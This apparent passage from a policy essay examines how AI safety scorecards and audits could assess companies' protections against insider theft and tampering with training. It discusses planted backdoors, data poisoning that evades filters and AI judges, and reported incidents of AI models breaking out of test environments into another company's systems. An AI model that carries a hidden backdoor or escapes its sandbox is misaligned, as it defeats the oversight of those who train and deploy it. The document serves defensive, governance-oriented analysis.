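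External testing has a similar weakness. Outside testers usually look for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, often by prompting the model and reading its answers. Banerjee and Aarne think this is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. They think testers who can also examine the weights have a better chance, though an attacker may design a backdoor to evade them too.

### Two example criteria

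The two criteria below illustrate how a scorecard could grade training integrity. A company that has published nothing would get "no evidence" instead of a zero.

The first illustration concerns approval of changes to training:

| Score | What the company does | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One person can change training alone | The company's own statement or a credible incident report |
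| 1 | A second person must approve changes to training code | A published policy |
| 2 | The rule also covers data, data filters and reward settings, with no exemption for executives or emergencies, and staff can't edit the record of approvals | A policy that states this scope, plus a yearly count of any breaches |
| 3 | An outsider has checked a sample of changes and tried to make one without approval | A signed statement from the outsider giving the dates, the systems covered and the overall result |

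The second person must be independent. If one engineer directs both the AI agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it, the company in effect has one-person approval.

Auditors already have some relevant guidance for the top score. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* recommend audits that cover training, validation, deployment and updates, and tell auditors to look for controls on data handling, model access and "update integrity". An auditor would still have to find out who can change what during training.

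The second illustration concerns independent checks for hidden behaviour:

| Score | What the company does | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the training team looks for hidden behaviour | The company's own statement or published test reports |
| 1 | A separate team looks for it by prompting the model | A description of whom the team reports to and which version it tested |
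| 2 | The team can also examine the weights, training records and earlier versions, and the company confirms that it released the version tested | A statement of the team's access and time, and a record that the fingerprints match |
| 3 | Outside checkers do the same work and have shown that they can find backdoors deliberately planted in test copies | The checkers' own report, including how well they did and what they couldn't examine |

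Without the planted backdoors, a report that the checkers found nothing could mean either that the model was clean or that the checkers weren't good enough. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, in which a company adds known malicious samples and checks whether the filters catch them. They also recommend practising attacks on isolated test systems, because poisoning a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars of computing.

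Even a 3 would show only that the checkers could find the kinds of backdoor someone had thought to plant, not that the released model was clean. New kinds keep appearing. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge couldn't filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. With another method, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data. Graders would have to update the test regularly, which would make scores from different years harder to compare.

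### Paperwork and secrecy

Such criteria would reward companies for paperwork at the lower scores. A company could earn a 1 for approval with a well-written policy that its engineers routinely ignore, and SaferAI's ratings have the same problem. The top scores are harder to earn this way because they depend on whether an outsider managed to make an unapproved change and whether the checkers found the planted backdoors. A scorecard could also limit the problem by giving much more weight to a 3 than to a 1.

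Stronger evidence is harder to get. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a government-enforced regime with audits, in-person inspections and penetration tests, in which government testers try to break in. Scorecard authors can't order any of this, so a company could score a 3 only if it agreed to let outsiders in. At first most companies would probably score 1 or get "no evidence".

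The other objection is that companies would have to reveal their defences. Some details should stay secret. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned examples that get past it. They also want the results of government-led attack exercises classified, with only anonymised lessons shared.

Neither illustration requires a company to publish how its filters work. An engineer who learns that every change needs a second person's approval gains little, because the rule is designed to work even when everyone knows about it. The results of the backdoor tests are more sensitive, since an attacker could learn from a list of missed backdoors which kind to use. The checkers could publish only whether they met a target set in advance and give the details to the company. Readers would then know less about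 the weaknesses and have to trust the checkers' choice of target.

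## Checking what companies say about their own security

A scorecard with better questions about insiders and training would still depend mostly on companies' own answers, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify. An answer is more useful to a grader if someone the company doesn't control could find out that it was false.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence open to a grader, strongest first, by how much it can establish about a control in use.

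| Evidence | What it can establish | Who could show it was false | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A control failed, or caught someone, on one occasion | Courts, investigators and the people accused | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Security certificate | An outside auditor tested ordinary controls on the systems covered | The auditor, or a customer who reads the full report | Systems outside the scope |
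| Whistleblower's account | What one person saw inside the company | Colleagues, or the company if it produces records | Whatever that person couldn't see |
| Risk report or system card | Which controls the company says it has now, and why it thinks they are enough | Employees, and partly outside reviewers | Redacted details, and usually any test of the controls |
| Survey answer | The company's position on one question | Employees | Whatever the survey didn't ask |
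| Policy | What the company intends or promises | Employees, or outsiders if the company visibly breaks it | Whether anyone carried it out |

Policies come last because a company can publish one without doing anything. Some policy pages don't contain a promise. In *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic writes that it has consistently advocated stronger cybersecurity at AI companies, then refers readers to a blog post without naming any controls.

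Even a detailed list of security controls can be hard to grade if it doesn't separate working controls from planned ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still displays the controls it planned in October 2024 for more capable models. They include an insider-threat programme, approval by several people before anyone can reach the weights, simulated insider attacks, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding" and said many of the measures were already in place, but didn't say which.

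By May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic was describing two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data as part of its security. A claim about existing controls is better evidence than a plan, because an employee who knew that one person could still get in alone would know the claim was false, although an outsider could not tell.

Risk reports go further because they contain arguments that outsiders can examine. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on the August report alone for their later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have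 vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't check whether two people really approve each change.

The August *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses tampering. Anthropic claims in it that there is a low risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which should include behaviour that an employee had secretly trained into a model. The section on this claim is less than a page long, but it improves on Anthropic's February sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which left out threats from people who intend harm.

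Employees are most likely to notice a false statement in such a report. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. The change protects secrets better, but fewer people can now compare the full text with what they see at work.

Public reports may never contain much about insiders. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes risk indicators for companies to report. The institute intends the insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators. That would improve oversight, but it wouldn't provide any more information for scorecards to use.

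A whistleblower can reveal problems that a company would rather not disclose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. He said the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that it did. His account is direct evidence that someone inside had serious doubts, but it doesn't establish that he was right, and he was in dispute with his former employer. A grader could reasonably trust a company's claims less after an account like this, but would need records or a second witness before lowering the company's grade.

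### What security certificates test

AI companies that sell to businesses often advertise two kinds of outside assurance, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Both involve an auditor, which makes them stronger evidence than anything a company writes about itself.

SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 software changes and check that a second person approved each one. The full report lists the tests and any failures, but companies normally show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

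ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results, and an outside body certifies this process. The current version lists 93 controls, including staff screening, separation of duties, logging and change management. A company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. Certificates last three years, with a smaller check each year.

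Either standard can therefore provide evidence about insider controls. But neither is tied to a particular class of attacker, so a certificate doesn't correspond to any of RAND's security levels. A company could pass both audits and still be unable to stop a skilled engineer from stealing the weights.

The company also chooses which systems the auditor examines. OpenAI, for example, advertises its SOC 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Customers care most about these products because they handle customers' data. Some controls, such as background checks and rules for staff laptops, probably apply across the whole company, but others may apply only to those products. Unless the stated scope includes the systems used for training, the audit is weak evidence about who can change training data or copy an unreleased model.

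The term "processing integrity" can mislead in the same way as "provenance" in the White House commitments. It refers to whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. An auditor could apply it to a training run, but companies generally use it for services such as payroll or payments, where customers need correct results.

A grader using certificates could ask for the scope statement, the type of report and the number of failed tests. Wording such as "aligned with", which Anthropic used for ISO 27001 in its 2024 plans, should earn less credit than a certificate, because a company can align with a standard without being audited.

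### Is Anthropic meeting its own standard?

One public dispute shows that even a fairly precise promise is hard to check. In November 2025, Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's security fell short of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, and had sent Anthropic an earlier version a month or two before.

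The argument concerned Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed which attackers it meant:

| Attacker | Covered by the standard? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
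| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Internal employees | Yes, but only those who pose "basic insider risk" |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and novel attacks | No |
| Sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state | No |

Stein-Perlman had noted that the exception depended on access to "systems that process model weights". An engineer who had this access or could request it counted as a sophisticated insider, even with no special skill at theft, while a salesperson without it posed only a basic risk.

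Habryka then reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon and Google run Claude in many data centres, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. The weights are therefore on those companies' machines.
3. If a senior executive gave the order, the host's own team could reach the machines, for instance by altering access logs.
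4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. Anthropic had itself published a paper on how to make this much harder, and most of the measures in it were not yet standard in data centres.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not protected against an attacker it had promised to stop.

Several people objected that no such company would attempt the theft. One argued that it would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely, and gave about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year. But he pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against types of attacker, whatever their motives. He reads the policy correctly. The low probability is a good reason not to worry much about this particular theft, but it doesn't show that Anthropic kept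 its promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave two different replies. He first wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. When Habryka followed up by email, Clinton replied that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concerns.

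Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, likewise argued that the exclusion put the scenario out of scope. He said that people at a hosting company can be "insiders" too, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He added that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them.

Habryka thought this stretched the word too far, and the policy gave him some support. It treated Anthropic's workforce and suppliers separately, and it required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment. His other evidence was weaker because it came from asking between five and 15 people and some language models, which agreed with him but had not written the policy.

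The broad reading also undermines Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion, which was that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he would have expected 50 to 100 from the policy. Karnofsky disputed this and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He was not sure, even after asking around, why the policy referred to access to "systems that process" them. This narrower reading excludes far fewer people, but it weakens his first defence, because Anthropic now has to stop attackers such as a data centre manager who has physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, though he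 said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

So the disagreement moved from the meaning of a word to whether someone with physical access could get the weights out. One commenter thought not, writing that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a moderately sophisticated team could probably read the weights while a typical machine was using them.

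The NCC Group review is the best outside evidence offered in the thread, because Anthropic had no control over it. But it covers only one company's servers and can't show how Google or Microsoft protects Claude. Habryka's fourth step is an informed guess. He showed that the policy was unclear and that outsiders could not confirm Anthropic was following it, but he did not show that Anthropic had violated it.

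Three kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- **A definition:** Anthropic could publish who counts as an insider and roughly how many people at each host have authorised access.
- **A technical record:** each host could confirm whether its machines keep the weights encrypted in memory, and whether Anthropic can check the access logs itself.
- **A test:** outside specialists could get physical access to the kind of machine that runs Claude, along with a cooperative manager, and try to extract a dummy model.

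The test would be the most convincing, but a failed attempt would show only that those specialists couldn't succeed in the time they had. Habryka and Karnofsky still disagreed at the end of the thread because outsiders can't arrange any of this without the companies' consent.

### How Anthropic's current policy treats insiders

Habryka suggested that the policy make an explicit exception for hosting companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

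Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains none of these. Anthropic has dropped the list of attackers along with the rest of the old ASL-3 text, and now promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections. The sophisticated insiders it excluded in 2025 are therefore probably still excluded, but readers can't tell from the current policy.

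The word "insider" has also broadened. Anthropic writes of "employees and other insiders" in one place and counts AI systems among insiders in another. Its strictest controls on staff are still only recommendations for the whole industry. In those recommendations, it also suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Habryka's scenario would no longer count.

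Anthropic says it became less specific because detailed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. This is a reasonable argument, and Karnofsky had drawn a similar lesson from the dispute. But a vague promise is harder to break, and Habryka could write his post only because Anthropic had named corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

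Anthropic commits to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without examining whether an engineer could steal the model weights.

### Four incidents as a test

Incidents are the only evidence in the ranking that doesn't start with someone describing a control. Of the four incidents below, three involve a company's own staff and one began outside the company.

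**Google.** In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took information about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. According to the indictment, he began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned his badge so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. The case is unusually well documented because it went before a jury.

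After charges against an employee became public in 2024, Google said it had investigated, found that he had stolen numerous documents and quickly referred the case to the authorities. The theft tested Google's ability to notice staff copying secrets, and Google caught him only after he had been removing files for months. Limits on access would have done little to prevent the theft, because he needed much of the information for his job.

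The unauthorised changes to xAI's instructions for Grok in February and May 2025 are the closest public cases to insider tampering. One of xAI's founders attributed the February change to an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. After the May incident, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review.

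If xAI's account is accurate, the control that failed was two-person approval. No outside investigator has published findings about who made the changes or why. Users noticed quickly because Grok started raising the same subject in unrelated conversations. A change to its training could have been much harder to notice.

**OpenAI.** The alleged spy whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had hidden it there about two days earlier, wrapped in toilet paper. Prosecutors say that cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised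 to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag.

Officials believe the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which does not require prosecutors to prove that he worked for anyone else. He has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI said it had reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

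The case tested physical security more than protection of the weights. OpenAI apparently found the device within days, which is to its credit, but it is unclear whether staff found it in a routine search or by luck. Anthropic's 2024 plans included regular sweeps for listening devices. None of the scorecards has a criterion for such sweeps.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software for sales and administration and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

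Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT information. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Anthropic said the agents had not reached source code, users' conversations with Claude or model weights, but that claim is self-reported.

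Cathedral started without a login, so this was not an insider attack. The attack tested how well Anthropic monitors its business software and separates it from the systems that hold its models. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation worked. But the kind of information stolen could still help someone recruit an insider, because salaries and private messages may reveal who feels underpaid or has lost faith in the company.

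None of the four scorecards has published a changed grade in response to these cases. For the two from October 2026, this is mainly because they came after the latest AI Safety Index. The next edition will be the first real chance for a panel to consider them.

The older cases had little effect on the scores because of how the scorecards work. Wang and colleagues counted only companies' own publications, so the indictment of Google's engineer did not count, although it appeared nine months before their cutoff. Google got no point for detecting insider threats, and would have got none even without the theft. SaferAI grades only published frameworks, and xAI's score rose over a period that included both changes to Grok. The Future of Life Institute treated those changes as a matter of openness.

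### Why counting incidents misleads

Deducting points for every published incident would probably make a scorecard's grades less accurate. Suppose insiders make ten attempts to steal or alter something at each of two companies. The first company detects eight and publishes them all, while the second detects two and publishes one. Counting published incidents would make the second company look eight times as safe, even though it missed eight attempts and the first missed only two.

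The number of incidents a company reports can depend heavily on how hard it looks for them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in its own records for similar cases and reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

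That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The number of known incidents rose between July and September because Anthropic found one it had missed, and if it had never looked, it could truthfully have said that it knew of none.

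These incidents involved AI models, but the same problem applies to employees, and it is worse for tampering than for theft. A theft may leave a record of the file transfer, and the stolen material may turn up at a competitor, but a model with a successfully planted backdoor passes its usual tests. The company can't disclose tampering it doesn't know about, so a record with no reported incidents may mean either excellent controls or very poor detection.

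Graders would learn more from how a company handled each incident: who discovered it, how long it had gone on, whether an outsider confirmed the company's account, and what changed afterwards. By these measures, OpenAI seems to have handled the alleged recording device, found after about two days, better than Google handled the theft. But the comparison covers only known incidents, and a recorder behind a television is easier to find than a few copied notes.

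Simulated attacks avoid much of this difficulty because the company knows how many attempts there were. If testers posing as dishonest employees made 20 attempts to alter training data and the security team noticed 15, the detection rate would be 75 percent. Anthropic planned simulated insider attacks in 2024. To use such tests as evidence, a grader would need the results and some assurance that the testers had really tried.

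## What audits could add to the evidence

Scorecard authors work outside the company and rely mostly on documents it chose to publish. An auditor working inside the company can compare those documents with its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such audits as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage works at AVERI, one of the organisations behind the proposal.

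An audit begins with the auditor and the company agreeing in writing on the standard the company must meet, the systems in scope and the period covered. The company then lets the auditor read its records and interview staff. The auditor picks examples of each control in use, checks whether the control worked, and signs an opinion on whether the company met the standard. An auditor who signs a careless opinion can lose clients or accreditation. The company's board usually gets the full report, while outsiders get a summary or nothing.

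### Did two people approve every change?

Suppose a company made 4,000 changes to its training code, data, data filters and reward settings while training a model from March to May. The company requires a second person to approve each change before it takes effect.

The auditor first needs a complete list of the changes, and takes it from the training systems' logs of which code and data they used. The approval system's records are not enough, because they would omit any change that bypassed approval. Before using the logs, the auditor checks that staff could not have edited them.

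The auditor then picks 60 changes at random and asks for the approval record of each. Any of these would count as an exception:

- Only the person who made the change approved it.
- The approval came after the change took effect.
- The approver was an AI agent directed by the engineer who made the change.
- The version used in training differed from the approved version.
- The company can't find the record.

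An auditor does not count a harmful change as an exception if a second person properly approved it, because the auditor is testing whether the company followed its rule, not whether the approver made a good decision.

If all 60 changes pass, the company probably followed the rule most of the time. If 5 percent of all changes had lacked proper approval, a sample of 60 would have had about a 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including none of them. For a sample of 25, the chance would have been about 28 percent.

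Sampling is much worse at catching a lone saboteur. A single unapproved change would have only a 1.5 percent chance of being among the 60 sampled. Since the records are electronic, the auditor could instead compare all 4,000 changes with the approval log automatically. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible. The auditor could then use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether approvers had read what they approved.

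Now suppose the auditor finds two exceptions among the 60. One was an emergency fix that nobody approved until the next morning, and the other was a change to a data filter that the engineer's own AI agent approved. Two in 60 suggests about 133 exceptions in the whole training run, though the true number could plausibly be as high as 400. The auditor would ask why they happened, examine both changes and decide whether the failures were serious enough to qualify the opinion. The public report might then read:

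> In our opinion, the company obtained independent approval for changes to training from 1 March to 31 May, except that one of the 60 changes we tested took effect before approval and another had no independent approver.

The public version would leave out the engineers' names, how the filter worked, and how the approval system could be bypassed. It would still give graders direct evidence about a control that none of the four scorecards clearly credits.

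### Current duties and promises

No American state yet requires an audit of this kind, although Illinois will from 2028. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Duty or promise | Status | Coverage of insiders and training | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding rules | Insider threats, including tampering with training data | Security reviews, with no yearly public audit |
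| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Theft and alteration of unreleased weights, including by insiders | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly audit from January 2028 |
| Anthropic's safety policy | In force | Whether the company followed its main procedures | Review about once a year |
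| OpenAI's safety framework | Company promise, published in 2025 | Security controls for its more dangerous models | Regular audits by third parties |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Neither named in the published commitments | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The EU code, which Meta declined to sign, has the most specific provisions on insiders. Its appendix on security calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same aims. But they report mainly to the European Commission's AI Office, so graders may never learn how well the companies carried out the measures.

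The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes them as very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. The engrossed Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". California's law has an equivalent clause.

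This wording covers both an insider who steals the weights and one who alters them, which is more than the 2023 White House commitment did. It less clearly covers poisoned training data, because an engineer who adds malicious examples never touches the weights directly, and the training run that changes them is authorised. A company could reasonably say its framework needs to cover only who can edit the weight file.

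The laws also require each company's framework to describe internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting among the Illinois law's distinctive features. These duties could help an employee report a senior colleague, but they don't require anyone to test the controls on that colleague.

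In its framework, OpenAI promises to have third-party auditors regularly validate its security controls and to summarise the findings publicly. If the summary includes the audits' scope and exceptions, it could give graders more evidence than Anthropic's review, which covers only procedure.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Among their developers, only those with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Graders are therefore unlikely to see an audit report before 2028.

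Under the engrossed text, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but still allow the approval test, since an auditor can count missing approvals in a secure room.

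The auditor must produce a signed report that covers:

- whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them;
- the methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

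Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

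Cooley (2026), another law firm, calls the audit a significant change from self-reported compliance. For insider threats, how much it changes depends on what each company promises. An auditor can test a commitment that two people must approve every change to training data, but has much less to test if the framework states only that the company maintains appropriate controls. A company with the vaguer commitment may therefore pass more easily. The required assessment of internal controls could reveal such a weakness, but the law doesn't specify a minimum level of security.

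Incident reports will do little to fill this gap. The engrossed bill counts unauthorised access to model weights, or altering or stealing them, as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an engineer could copy a model to a competitor's server without triggering a duty to report under that provision. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

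### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

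The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee review compliance |

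The published descriptions of the accord don't mention insider risk or controls on who can change training. The internal controls they describe concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also refers to models that access systems "in unexpected ways".

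Audits could still cover training integrity indirectly. The accord calls for monitoring models during training as well as deployment, so an auditor might check how a company would notice that a model had developed strange behaviour. But the auditor could do this without asking who had access to the training data. Whether an audit covers insiders will depend on the standards the company adopts and the contract it signs.

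Companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, although an audit needs a standard to test against. The auditor could spend that month planning or looking at existing controls, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be checking its own work. The board committees have to meet by the day the standards are due, so they may have plans to review but little evidence that new controls work.

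Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulatory. The published commitments do not include releasing the auditors' findings. By January, graders may be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor is examining.

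### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Under most of these arrangements, the company pays the auditor. Even an honest auditor then has a reason to be lenient, since it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A company could also ask several firms how they would treat late approvals and hire one that wouldn't count them as exceptions.

Illinois bans some of the worst conflicts of interest. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

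Some auditors want tighter rules for their own profession. An auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and could gain from accreditation rules that keep out competitors, which is a reason to examine the details of such rules. But the concern is sound, because without common requirements, a firm that tests five changes could charge less than one that tests 60.

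Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between audit firms and the companies they audit. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their model for oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A similar body for AI could re-examine a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from audit firms that missed obvious failures.

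An independent audit could still test only procedure. In the approval example, an independent auditor could correctly report that all 4,000 changes had two approvals even if the second approver never read them. To learn whether approval works, the auditor would have to submit harmful test changes and count how many the reviewers stopped. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's approach.

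### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | What it offers | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies more on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More access to internal information, less reliance on company statements and a broader view of the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
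| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels differ from RAND's security levels, which rate companies by the attackers they can withstand. For example, an AAL-2 audit could give good evidence that a company has poor security.

Testing approvals for a training run would fit AAL-2 better than AAL-1, because it depends on internal records and covers how staff work as well as what the model does. At AAL-2, executives might still be able to falsify both the training logs and the approval log, and ruling that out would require AAL-4.

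The scale would help graders distinguish stronger audit evidence from weaker. Its scope is also broad enough to cover insider threats, since it includes information security, governance and models used only inside the company. The executive summary cites model theft as an example of an information security risk and recommends access that includes training processes. Auditors would still need specific tests for secret changes to training.

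A company could advertise "AAL-2" as a mark of good security, when the level describes only the depth of the audit. AAL-1 could also make limited checks look more reassuring than they are. Publishing the auditor's opinion and exceptions next to the level would help with both problems.

Deep audits require expertise in AI training, security and company governance, and too few auditors may have all three. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, companies may get superficial checks that are still called deep audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract specialist work. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit from more demand for audits.

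An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues want findings to include the conditions under which they are valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an opinion on two-person approval could lapse if the company let AI agents approve changes. Monitoring could alert the auditor to such a change before the next yearly visit.

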